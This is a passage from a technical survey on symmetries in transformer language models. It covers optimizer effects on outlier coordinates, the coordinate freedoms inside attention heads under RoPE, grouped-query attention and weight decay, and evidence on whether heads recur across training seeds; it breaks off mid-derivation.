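Kaul and colleagues found that, within one trained copy of a model, the same outlier coordinates are large whatever the input text. There is much less direct evidence about whether outlier coordinates recur across seeds. McCann found that the rotations between Pythia copies look random, which suggests that coordinates with the same index do not generally correspond. An outlier in one copy may still have a counterpart at a different index in another.

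One training run of a GPT-2-sized model shows how the starting weights might select the coordinate. The random initial vector for the word "the" had its most extreme value, about −3.7, at coordinate 275. Because "the" is common, this pulled the coordinate's average over ordinary text away from zero, and the first few updates pushed it further in the same direction. By step 600, the coordinate mostly encoded how common each possible next token is, with smaller contributions from two others. With different starting weights, other coordinates would presumably have taken this role, so the role could recur across runs at different indices, though a single run cannot establish that.

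Kaul and colleagues suspect instead that outlier coordinates are by-products of the optimizer with no meaningful content, because they do not depend on the input. But a coordinate that is large on every text can still shift the predictions towards common words, as a constant term would. Finding outlier coordinates in every trained copy would not show that the same ones recur. That would require matching them between seeds by how they vary over texts and how they affect the output.

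### Which optimizers respect rotations

Singh gives a general test for optimizers that use only the current gradient. Write the gradient of a weight matrix as $G$, and suppose that a change of coordinates turns it into $GQ$ for a rotation $Q$. The update $\Phi$ respects all such rotations exactly when it has the form

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G,$$

where $H$ is any matrix computed from $GG^\top$. This product stays the same under the rotation, because $GQQ^\top G^\top = GG^\top$. A matrix that writes to the stream has its stream coordinates on the other side, where the transposed condition applies.

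Gradient descent satisfies both conditions, with $H$ equal to the step size times the identity matrix. So does the basic step of Muon, a newer optimizer that replaces the gradient matrix $G$, with singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, by $UV^\top$. This keeps the directions in which the gradient acts but makes its effect equally strong along each of them. When $G$ has full row rank, $UV^\top$ equals $(GG^\top)^{-1/2}G$. Shampoo also respects rotations, because it rescales the gradient with whole matrices rather than coordinate by coordinate. RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor fail for the same reason as Adam, since each applies a nonlinear function to individual coordinates.

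Singh checked these predictions with pairs of twin models, small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 47. The twins computed the same function at the start, but one twin's query and key matrices had been randomly rotated in each head. Both saw the same data in the same order. After one step with Adam, the twins' outputs differed by about 10,000 times as much as those of two copies that differed only by a tiny random error. By the end of training, the twins' query-key maps differed by 56 per cent. With SGD, and with a version of Adam that uses one scale for all coordinates, the twins differed no more than the copies did.

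So rotating the starting weights of a model trained with Adam can lead to a different function, rather than a rotated copy of the same trained model. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) similarly points out that two models that differ only by a rotation of the whole residual stream stay equivalent at every step under SGD, but not under Adam.

Adam may also benefit from the usual coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model less well after a random rotation of the space of all weights. Elhage and colleagues saw no such loss, but they rotated the residual stream, which keeps each layer's weights separate. Rotating the whole weight space mixes weights from different layers, and it did more harm than rotating within layers. Adam's advantage may therefore come from other structure in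 the weights and not from the axes of the stream.

### Whether changing the optimizer removes the axes

Replacing Adam is not always enough. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens each, varying the optimizer, the normalisation gains and the connection between the token embeddings (the learned vectors for the tokens) and the stream.

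| Optimizer | Gains | Learned projection around the embeddings | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | One per coordinate | No | 1,575 |
| Muon, including the embeddings | One per coordinate | No | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | One per coordinate | Yes | 703 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | One shared | No | 67 |
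| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | One shared | Yes | 0.04 |

The symmetry argument explains this pattern well. Separate gains tie training to the stream's axes, and so does using Adam for embeddings that feed directly into the stream. The projection puts a full matrix between the embeddings and the stream, so Adam's axes no longer coincide with the stream's. Only the last model has neither tie, and its kurtosis is almost exactly what random directions would give. Park and colleagues then trained this design on a trillion tokens and again found no outliers. They did not try it at other model sizes. Their comparison also includes no model that uses Adam throughout and has both architectural changes, so it does not show how much Muon contributes to the final result.

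The results from Kaul and colleagues fit this explanation only in part. OrthoAdam brought the kurtosis down to 3.0 only when combined with a single gain and a modified softmax. The kurtosis was 381 with separate gains and 188 with LayerNorm, as the explanation would predict, but it was also 323 with a single gain and the ordinary softmax. In a Llama-style model with a single gain, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis of all tokens after the first at about 170, the same as with Adam, while adding the modified softmax reduced it to 6.9. The softmax acts on attention scores, not on stream coordinates, so it should not favour an axis. The ordinary softmax also cannot be sufficient for outliers, because Park and colleagues' final model kept it. Outliers may persist under OrthoAdam partly because it scrambles the preferred axes without removing them.

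There is evidence that the outliers depend on the architecture as well as on Adam. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) removed the usual normalisation layers and compensated with other changes, such as making each layer's contribution to the stream smaller. A 7-billion-parameter model of this kind, trained with a standard variant of Adam, matched the loss of the ordinary design. Its kurtosis never exceeded 10, compared with over 600 in the ordinary model. *μnit Scaling* (2025) likewise reports models of 1 to 13 billion parameters whose layer inputs have no outliers after a change in parametrisation, though it does not identify the mechanism.

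He and colleagues measure kurtosis differently, so their figures are not comparable with the ones above. They compute the root-mean-square size of each coordinate over many inputs, then take the kurtosis of those sizes without subtracting their mean. The minimum is 1, and a stream without preferred axes should give a value between 1 and about 3. By this measure, a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm scored 61.4 when trained with Adam and 5.1 with SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates derived from the gradients. SOAP removed most of the effect even though LayerNorm has a separate gain for each coordinate.

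Making Adam less adaptive also reduces outliers. When $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v_t}$, Adam divides every coordinate by nearly the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum. In the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, raising $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ brought the peak kurtosis below 10 but slowed training considerably. Lower learning rates reduced outliers as well.

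Changing the optimizer only for fine-tuning has a weaker effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than models fine-tuned with Adam on four benchmarks, but not on all of them.

### What rotation can and cannot change

An identity from He and colleagues separates the part of this phenomenon that depends on coordinates from the part that does not. Let $X$ be a table of activations with $n$ inputs as rows and $d$ coordinates as columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1, and let $K$ be their version of kurtosis. Then

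$$n^2 d\,K + \sum_{i\neq j}\left(X^\top X\right)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\left(XX^\top\right)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The right side depends only on dot products between the activation vectors of different inputs, so rotating the stream does not change it. A rotation can only move part of this total between $K$ and the sum next to it, which measures how strongly different coordinates vary together. When the model gives many inputs similar activation vectors, the total is large, so $K$ can be large too.

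This is where He and colleagues found the outliers. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had the most similar activation vectors, with average similarity peaking above 0.8. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses the same identity to explain the optimizer's role. It argues that Adam is poor at building up relationships between coordinates and so forces the total into $K$, whereas SOAP spreads it over many directions. This is a plausible explanation of why large values end up on the axes, but the paper's models process images, not language.

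In many language models, the first token's activation vector is far longer than those of other tokens, and this is true in every rotated basis because rotation preserves length. The first token also attracts most of the attention from many heads when they have nothing useful to copy, which is called an attention sink. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) reproduced both effects in transformers with one to three layers trained on an artificial copying task. Replacing Adam with SGD removed the unusually long vectors, so the optimizer can affect vector length as well as the choice of axes. However, attention sinks do not require outliers, since they persisted in the outlier-free model that Park and colleagues trained.

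### Dropout

Elementwise dropout also acts on individual coordinates. At each training step, it sets each coordinate to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs does not change the distribution of the results, but rotating them does. Dropout applied to the stream, or to what layers write to it, therefore privileges the stream's axes even if the optimizer does not.

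Its effect is probably the opposite of Adam's. Suppose a later layer computes $c = \sum_i w_i x_i$ from the stream. Dropout adds random noise to this sum with variance

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the dropout noise has a standard deviation of 33 per cent of $c$ if a single coordinate carries all of $c$, and 1.2 per cent if 768 coordinates carry equal shares. Training with dropout should therefore favour directions that spread over many coordinates.

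The measurements from He and colleagues agree with this. When they removed dropout from three 125-million-parameter designs trained with Adam, the kurtosis rose from 25.6 to 46.7, from 4.5 to 28.8 and from 3.6 to 7.1. A preference for spreading still favours some directions over others, but the kurtosis test would miss it because those directions lower the kurtosis instead of raising it. He and colleagues used SOAP only in models without dropout, so their results do not show how dropout affects the axes when the optimizer no longer favours them.

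## Attention heads: which parts are fixed and which are free

An attention head reads from the residual stream and writes to it, but computes with shorter vectors. In GPT-2 small, each head converts the stream's 768 numbers into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. We can change the coordinates of these vectors almost freely without affecting the output, but we cannot mix one head with another. Heads are therefore fixed units, like neurons, but the coordinates within each head are even freer than those of the stream.

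### Two products determine what a head does

The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j$. Let $M$ be any invertible matrix of the head's size. Replacing $W_Q$ by $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $M^{-\top}W_K$ leaves every score unchanged, because

$$(MW_Q)^\top(M^{-\top}W_K) = W_Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top}W_K = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

For example, if a head with two dimensions has a query $q = (1, 1)$ and a key $k = (3, -1)$, the score is $1\cdot 3 + 1\cdot(-1) = 2$. Doubling the first coordinate of the query and halving that of the key gives $(2, 1)$ and $(1.5, -1)$, and the score is still $3 - 1 = 2$.

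Values work the same way. Replacing $W_V$ by $NW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_ON^{-1}$ leaves $W_OW_V$ unchanged for any invertible $N$. The matrices $M$ and $N$ can be chosen independently, and each head can have its own pair, as Zhao and colleagues note in their survey.

A head of size 64 thus has $64^2 = 4{,}096$ free dimensions in its queries and keys and another 4,096 in its values and outputs. The total of 8,192 is about 4 per cent of the 196,608 weights in a head of GPT-2 small. Morrow (2026) shows in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that this share is $1/(2H)$ for a layer of $H$ heads whose sizes add up to the width of the stream, so it would be one half for a layer with a single full-sized head. For a whole transformer with 110 million parameters, Wang and Wang (2025) count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries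 in Transformer Architectures*, about as many as 144 heads of size 64 would have.

Some models, including GPT-2, also add a constant vector to each query, key and value. The constant in the keys has no effect because it adds the same number to every score in a row, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The constant in the values adds the same vector to the output at every position, because attention weights sum to one, so the layer's output constant could replace it. Morrow trained a small GPT model with several optimizers and found that the gradient of the key constants was numerically zero under all of them. Comparing the key constants between two seeds would therefore reveal nothing about what the models learned.

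### When two attention layers are identical

The cancellations above show that $M$ and $N$ leave the output unchanged, but they do not rule out other changes that would also preserve it, such as mixing two heads. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that there are no others, apart from exceptional cases. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate the theorem as follows.

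Take two attention layers without rotary encoding, and suppose that they produce the same output for every input sequence of every length. Suppose also that

1. every query, key, value and output matrix has full rank, meaning that it uses all the dimensions of its head; and
2. within each layer, no two heads have the same query-key map.

Then the layers have the same number of heads, and one can turn the first layer into the second by reordering its heads and choosing an $M$ and an $N$ for each.

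The rank condition excludes heads with unused parts. If one of a head's 64 value coordinates were always zero, the column of $W_O$ that multiplies it could contain anything, and no invertible $N$ would account for the difference. If all the values were zero, the queries and keys would be arbitrary too, and one could add or delete such heads freely.

Two heads with the same query-key map attend to the same positions, so only the sum of their value-output maps affects the layer's output. Each value-output map is a sum of 64 simpler maps, each of which reads one direction and writes another. The two heads could exchange some of these simpler maps without changing the layer's output, but then neither would match any single head in the original layer. The second condition excludes this case.

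The layers' outputs must match each other on long inputs as well as short ones. On a text of one token, every head gives that token all its attention, so only the sum of the value-output maps matters. The heads can be told apart on longer texts because their attention patterns differ.

The proof starts by subtracting the second layer from the first. The difference is itself an attention layer whose output is always zero. It contains the heads of both layers, with the sign of the second layer's value-output maps reversed. Tran, Vo and colleagues show that heads with different query-key maps cannot cancel each other on every input unless all their value-output maps are zero. This is because the softmax makes each head's weights depend on exponentials of a different function of the input, and different exponentials are linearly independent, just as no fixed multiple of $e^{x}$ equals $e^{2x}$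 for every $x$.

The rank condition rules out heads with a zero value-output map. So every head in the first layer must share its query-key map with a head in the second, and their value-output maps must be equal so that they cancel. If two pairs of full-rank matrices have the same product, an invertible matrix relates them. This matrix is $M$ for the queries and keys and $N$ for the values and outputs.

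Randomly drawn weights meet both conditions with probability one. In layers that meet them, heads form a discrete set, like neurons. For example, concatenating the value vectors of GPT-2 small's 12 heads gives a list of 768 numbers, with one block per head. The allowed changes can reorder the blocks and mix numbers within each block, but they can't mix numbers from different blocks. The architecture therefore privileges the division into blocks, but no axis inside a block.

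Reordering heads is also a training symmetry, for the same reasons as reordering neurons. If two seeds produced the same layer up to these changes, head 5 in the first model would be equally likely to correspond to any of the 12 heads in the second. Even between matched heads, coordinate 17 of the queries in one model would have no particular relation to coordinate 17 in the other.

### Rotary encoding ties coordinates together in pairs

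The theorem above also covers models such as GPT-2, which encode position by adding a vector to each token's representation. This shifts the input to the attention layer but does not alter what happens inside it. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most recent open models use, acts inside the head. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates pair $p$ at position $i$ by the angle $i\varphi_p$. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the score, which becomes

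$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{i-j}W_K\,x_j.$$

Here $R_{i-j}$ turns each pair by $(i-j)\varphi_p$. Because this matrix stands between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$, most choices of $M$ no longer cancel.

In the example above, suppose that RoPE inserts a quarter turn, which takes the key $(3, -1)$ to $(1, 3)$. The score is then $1 + 3 = 4$. With the rescaled vectors, the quarter turn takes $(1.5, -1)$ to $(1, 1.5)$ and the score is $2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1.5 = 3.5$, so rescaling only one coordinate of the pair is no longer allowed. Rescaling both coordinates by the same factor is still allowed. For example, doubling the whole query and halving the whole key gives $(2, 2)$ and $(1.5, -0.5)$. The quarter turn takes this key to $(0.5, 1.5)$, and the score is again 4.

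In general, the scores stay the same if

$$M^\top R\,M^{-\top} = R, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad M^\top R = R\,M^\top,$$

for every rotation $R$ that RoPE can insert. To see which matrices satisfy this, divide $M^\top$ into blocks of two rows and two columns, one for each combination of pairs. Let $B$ be the block that links pair $p$ to pair $q$. As the distance between tokens grows, pair $p$ turns at one speed and pair $q$ at another. A fixed matrix $B$ cannot convert a steady turn at one speed into a steady turn at another, so $B$ must be zero.

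That leaves the blocks that link a pair to itself, which must commute with rotations of the plane. Writing out $BJ = JB$ for the quarter turn $J$ shows that

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} a & -b\\ b & a\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a rotation combined with a scaling by $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. So each pair has one free rotation, which the queries and keys must share, and one free scaling, which enlarges the queries and shrinks the keys. Tran, Bui and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those of the first theorem, the only other symmetries of a RoPE layer are reordering heads and the usual free choice of $N$.

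For a head of size 64, RoPE reduces the free dimensions of the queries and keys from 4,096 to 64, two for each of 32 pairs. RoPE does not rotate the values, so they keep their 4,096, and the head's total falls from 8,192 to 4,160. Morrow and *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* describe the same reduction for queries and keys, from the square of the head size to the head size.

The derivation assumes that all pairs turn at different speeds. *Power Law Graph Attention* (Gokden, 2026) states this condition explicitly, and the standard speeds satisfy it. Pairs with equal speeds could mix. Some models, including Pythia, rotate only some of each head's coordinates, and any invertible matrix can still mix the rest.

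The different speeds also prevent pairs from being reordered. In a head of size 64 with the usual settings, the first pair turns by one radian per token, while the last takes about 47,000 tokens to complete a turn. If two training runs with different seeds produce the same head, pair 5 in one must correspond to pair 5 in the other, although the directions within the pair remain arbitrary. A pair's number is therefore informative across seeds, unlike a neuron's or a head's.

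Tran, Bui and colleagues suggest that RoPE is popular partly because its smaller symmetry group leaves fewer redundant weights, so a layer of the same size can represent more functions. For a head of GPT-2 small's dimensions, RoPE reduces the number of redundant weights by 4,032 out of about 98,000 query and key weights, so this is unlikely to explain much of its popularity. Morrow observes that RoPE's designers seem to have had other reasons for proposing it.

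### Heads that share keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when a model generates text. Such a layer can be treated as an ordinary one in which the heads in each group have identical key matrices and identical value matrices. A change of coordinates has to keep these matrices identical, so all heads in a group must use the same $M$ for their keys and the same $N$ for their values.

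Morrow calculates the effect for Llama-2-70B, whose attention layers have 64 heads of size 128 in 8 groups. Without sharing or RoPE, the queries and keys of one layer would have $64\times128^2 = 1{,}048{,}576$ free dimensions. Sharing reduces this to $8\times128^2 = 131{,}072$, and RoPE reduces it further to $8\times128 = 1{,}024$. The values and outputs still have 131,072 free dimensions.

Grouping also restricts how one can reorder heads. The heads within a group can change places, and so can whole groups, but a head can't move to another group without losing the keys it depends on. To find exact counterparts between two seeds, one must therefore match groups as well as heads.

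### Weight decay leaves only rotations

Everything so far concerns the function that a head computes. Training also depends on the separate matrices, because weight decay penalises the sum of their squared entries,

$$\lVert W_Q\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_K\rVert_F^2.$$

Suppose that the penalty's two terms, one for $W_Q$ and one for $W_K$, both equal 1. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ keeps the scores the same but raises the penalty from 2 to $4 + \tfrac14 = 4.25$. A rotation changes neither term. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, note that a general invertible matrix changes the penalty, and conclude that only rotations and reflections preserve all three of the output, the lengths of the activation vectors and the penalty.

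One can follow this through training by looking at the imbalance between the two matrices,

$$C = W_QW_Q^\top - W_KW_K^\top.$$

Morrow proves that $C$ stays constant under gradient descent with very small steps if the loss depends only on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Let $\Gamma$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that product. The gradients for the two matrices are then $W_K\Gamma^\top$ and $W_Q\Gamma$, so both $W_QW_Q^\top$ and $W_KW_K^\top$ change at the rate

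$$-\left(W_K\Gamma^\top W_Q^\top + W_Q\Gamma W_K^\top\right),$$

and their difference does not change. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ adds $-2\lambda$ times each matrix to its own rate, so $C$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$. When it reaches zero, the two matrices are balanced, and the only changes of coordinates that keep them balanced are rotations and reflections.

Balance also minimises the penalty over all choices of $M$. This minimum is twice the sum of the singular values of the query-key map, which are the factors by which the map stretches vectors along its own set of perpendicular directions. Weight decay therefore narrows the choice of coordinates inside the head and also influences the function itself, by favouring query-key maps with small singular values.

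Morrow tested how $C$ behaves by training a small GPT model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, for 5,000 steps. The size of $C$ stayed constant with plain stochastic gradient descent and fell slowly with weight decay added. It changed a good deal with AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models. Query matrices outgrew key matrices in some heads and the reverse happened in others, most strongly in the earliest layer. In one run, Morrow restored the balance every 200 steps by changing only the free coordinates, and this did not affect the loss.

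The table shows how many degrees of freedom remain in a head of size 64. A rotation in $n$ dimensions has $n(n-1)/2$ degrees of freedom, which is 2,016 for $n = 64$, and each RoPE pair keeps one angle.

| Allowed changes | Queries and keys | Values and outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that preserve the function, without RoPE | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| All that preserve the function, with RoPE | 64 | 4,096 | 4,160 |
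| Those that also preserve weight decay, without RoPE | 2,016 | 2,016 | 4,032 |
| Those that also preserve weight decay, with RoPE | 32 | 2,016 | 2,048 |

Even the last two rows describe symmetries of the loss, which not every optimizer preserves. Singh's twin models showed that Adam does not preserve these rotational symmetries.

Engineers can use the remaining freedom to choose convenient coordinates. Bento and Seabra trained rotations that spread out large activations in the values and MLPs of Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small open model. They left the queries and keys unchanged because one angle per pair gives too little freedom to suppress outliers. At full precision, the perplexity was 9.56 with and without the rotations, as expected if they preserve the function. With the weights stored in 4 bits, the rotations lowered the perplexity from 27.69 to 16.76.

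### Descriptions that do not depend on coordinates

Comparing heads from two seeds requires descriptions that do not depend on $M$ or $N$. The two residual streams may also differ by a rotation $R$. Let $G = W_Q^\top W_K$ be a head's query-key map and $H = W_OW_V$ its value-output map. $G$ and $H$ do not depend on $M$ or $N$, but rotating the stream turns them into $RGR^\top$ and $RHR^\top$. The table shows how this affects some common measurements, for heads without RoPE and with the normalisation gains folded into the weights.

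| Quantity | Change of coordinates inside the head | Rotation of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern on a given text | Same | Same |
| Coordinates of a query, key or value | Change | Same |
| Angle between two keys | Changes | Same |
| Entries of the two maps | Same | Change |
| Singular values of the two maps | Same | Same |
| Subspaces that the head reads from and writes to | Same | Rotate with the stream |

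Attention patterns are the simplest basis-free description of a head. If two heads attend to the same positions on many texts, the agreement can't be a product of the choice of coordinates. But the patterns don't show what a head copies, so a full comparison also needs the value-output map or the head's effect on the predictions. Removing the head measures that effect, and this measurement doesn't depend on coordinates either. Kim found that ranking heads by the effect of their removal gave identical pruning decisions for rescaled versions of the same model, whereas ranking them by their gradients did not.

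Singular values show how many directions a map uses and how strongly it uses each. For the value-output map, only the ratios between singular values are basis-free, because scaling the whole residual stream by some factor requires every head to scale its output by the same factor.

The rows of $W_V$ span the part of the stream that a head can copy from, and the columns of $W_O$ span the part that it can write to. These subspaces are the same whatever $M$ and $N$ are. In another seed they may lie elsewhere in the stream, but the angles between them are comparable. If a head in one model writes to the directions from which a later head forms its queries, the corresponding heads in the other model should be connected in the same way.

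If two models share the coordinates of the residual stream, one can compare their attention heads' maps directly. Tran, Bui and colleagues make a small correction to the query-key maps, match heads by the distance $\lVert G_1 - G_2\rVert_F^2 + \lVert H_1 - H_2\rVert_F^2$, and then align the coordinates inside each matched pair.

In a model with RoPE, $G$ is still basis-free but no longer fully determines the head's scores. The scores depend on the maps $G(\Delta) = W_Q^\top R_\Delta W_K$, one for each distance $\Delta$ between tokens. Each map is a sum of contributions from the coordinate pairs, so we can also ask how much a head relies on pairs that rotate quickly or slowly.

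### Predicting a head's role from its weights

If basis-free quantities describe a head's function, they should help predict what the head does. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, tests this with a number $\rho$ that measures how much a RoPE head's scores can depend on distance:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\Delta\in D}\frac{\lVert G(\Delta) - G(0)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert G(0)\rVert_F^2}.$$

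The set $D$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model can handle. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's scores do not depend on distance for the distances in $D$, whatever the text. For a head of size 64 in a model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, $\rho$ would, in the simplest case, be about 0.03 if the head used only the slowest pair and about 1.9 if it used only the fastest.

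Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head, which looks for earlier occurrences of the current token. Bento measured this behavior by running the models on repeating sequences of random tokens, whereas $\rho$ can be calculated from the weights alone. The table gives the rank correlation between the two measures, where −1 would mean that they rank the heads in exactly opposite orders.

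| Model | Parameters | Rank correlation | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

The direction of the correlation makes sense because an induction head has to recognise a matching token wherever it occurs, and strong dependence on distance would interfere with this. The same relationship appears in four separately trained models, which suggests that it reflects what induction requires rather than an accident of one training run.

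However, $\rho$ only narrows the search for induction heads. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the lowest 30 per cent by $\rho$ contains about 300, most of which are not among the ten strongest induction heads. Bento describes $\rho$ as a measure of capacity. A head with a high value may still ignore distance on a particular text, and a head with a low value may match content for some purpose other than induction.

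The invariance of $\rho$ is also incomplete. Adding the same number to every score in a row does not change the attention pattern, but a part of $G$ that does only this can still change $\rho$. Bento expects weight decay to keep such parts small.

Bento also used $\rho$ to decide which heads to modify when adapting a model to longer texts with YaRN, a method that changes the speeds at which the pairs turn. Applying YaRN to all of Mistral-7B's heads raised the perplexity on short texts from 7.63 to 19.37, compared with 12.92 when it was applied only to the half with the highest $\rho$. The experiment did not include a randomly chosen half for comparison, so part of this improvement may come from changing fewer heads.

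Other basis-free quantities may distinguish other kinds of heads. Bento suggests a profile for each head that combines the eigenvalues of $G$, the singular values of $H$ and the size of $GH - HG$, which measures how much the order of the two maps matters. Gokden describes a method, Autonomy-of-Heads, that uses the singular values of the query-key map to separate two kinds of head without running the model. Retrieval heads, which look up relevant information in earlier text, have a few dominant singular values, while the singular values of streaming heads are more evenly spread.

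None of this shows that a particular head recurs across seeds. Two heads can have the same singular values but read different information, because singular values measure how strongly a map acts along its directions, not what those directions represent. Similar singular values can suggest candidate matches, but one would still need to compare the heads on the same texts.

### What the theorem does not cover

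The theorem concerns two layers whose outputs agree exactly. Trained copies of a model never agree exactly, and a small difference in output does not guarantee a small difference between the maps of matched heads. The theorem's requirement that no two heads have identical query-key maps shows why. Randomly drawn weights never violate it exactly, but many heads in trained models give most of their attention to the first token. On ordinary text, two such heads have nearly the same attention pattern even if their query-key maps differ, so they could exchange part of what they copy with little effect on the output.

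The theorem also requires agreement on every possible input, but a layer receives only some of these in practice. For instance, LayerNorm without gains produces vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. A part of the query-key map that depends only on this sum never affects a score, so two heads can differ in it and still behave identically inside the model. More generally, if activations hardly vary in some directions, the data only weakly determine what a head does with those directions, and heads trained from different seeds may treat them differently.

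Wang and Wang extend their result to complete transformers by combining one group of changes for each layer, but this omits rotations of the residual stream, which must act on all the layers at once. Tran, Bui and colleagues state that, as far as they know, nobody has fully characterised the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. Two models could also produce nearly the same output without having matching layers. For example, a head that copies information might be in layer 3 of one model and layer 4 of another if no other part uses that information until layer 10.

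Finally, one computation may involve several heads. Induction normally requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came before, and the later head uses this record to find the right place to copy from. According to Bento, this is why $\rho$, which describes each head separately, predicts induction only imperfectly.

Heads in the same layer can also divide a task between them. Suppose a model needs to copy 128 independent directions from the previous token, but each head can copy only 64. Two heads must then attend to the previous token, and the function the model computes doesn't determine which head copies which directions. A model trained from one seed might copy syntax in one head and meaning in the other, while a model trained from another seed mixes the two. The combined value-output map could be the same in both models even if no single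 head in the first closely matched one in the second. To detect that the combined maps match, researchers would need to sum the maps of heads with similar attention patterns and compare the sums, as well as comparing individual heads.

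## Whether attention heads recur in practice

Attention heads are discrete units, so a head in one trained model could have an exact counterpart in another, but symmetry does not determine whether training produces one. Saying that heads recur can mean that every trained copy of a model contains some head of a given type, such as an induction head. It can also mean that a particular head has a close match in another copy, or that the match is also in the same layer. The evidence is strongest for the recurrence of head types.

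### Types of head

Induction heads are the best-documented type of attention head. Much of the early evidence in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* came from models with one to three layers and no MLPs. In those with two or three layers, induction heads formed during training just as the models became better at using earlier text to predict later text.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, searched 12 public models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated once. The top-scoring 2 per cent of heads were mostly in the early-middle layers. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown by a prompt's examples, were slightly deeper.

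Some heads will always rank in the top 2 per cent, so removing heads and measuring the effect gives better evidence that the type recurs. Xu (2026) reports in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* that a group of three to six heads is necessary for induction in every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters. In a GPT-2-sized model, removing six heads lowered accuracy on an induction test from 16.1 to 0.85 per cent. Removing six other heads from the same layers lowered it only to 10.6 per cent. Three of the first six were induction heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The evidence is weaker for the three largest models, which got only 1 to 5 per cent of the test right with no heads removed.

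*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and text length, and found that the training step at which induction heads emerged also varied little between seeds.

Models of different sizes can share a type of attention head but depend on it to different degrees. In the 70-million-parameter model, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either induction heads or function-vector heads did similar damage to learning from examples in the prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Some function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

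### How closely individual heads match

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked for matches between individual heads in 1,210 trained models, which covered 26 configurations of a GPT-style design. Twenty-four of these combined 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and with Adam or AdamW as the optimizer. They trained 50 seeds of each. The other two were 12-layer GPT-2 small models, one for each optimizer, with five seeds each.

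They ran every model on the same 100 prompts and treated each head's attention pattern on a prompt $p$ as one long list of weights, $A_i(p)$. The stability of head $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\left(A_i(p),\,A^{(n)}_j(p)\right),$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts, $n$ runs over the other $N-1$ copies and $j$ over the heads in the same layer of copy $n$. In words, it is the similarity between a head and its best match, averaged over the other copies.

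In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models and largest in the 8- and 12-layer models, where the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through.

This dip occurs because the middle-layer heads of different copies attend to different positions. The free choice of coordinates cannot explain it, since attention patterns do not depend on the basis and searching the whole layer accounts for the arbitrary order of heads.

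### What unrelated heads would score

The score of 0.70 is harder to judge because Bali and colleagues report no chance baseline. Unrelated heads would score well above zero, because attention weights are never negative, the first token can attend only to itself, and the method keeps the best of 8 or 16 candidates.

For example, suppose that one head always attends to the first token and another spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. On a text of $T$ tokens, the cosine between their patterns is

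$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1T\right)},$$

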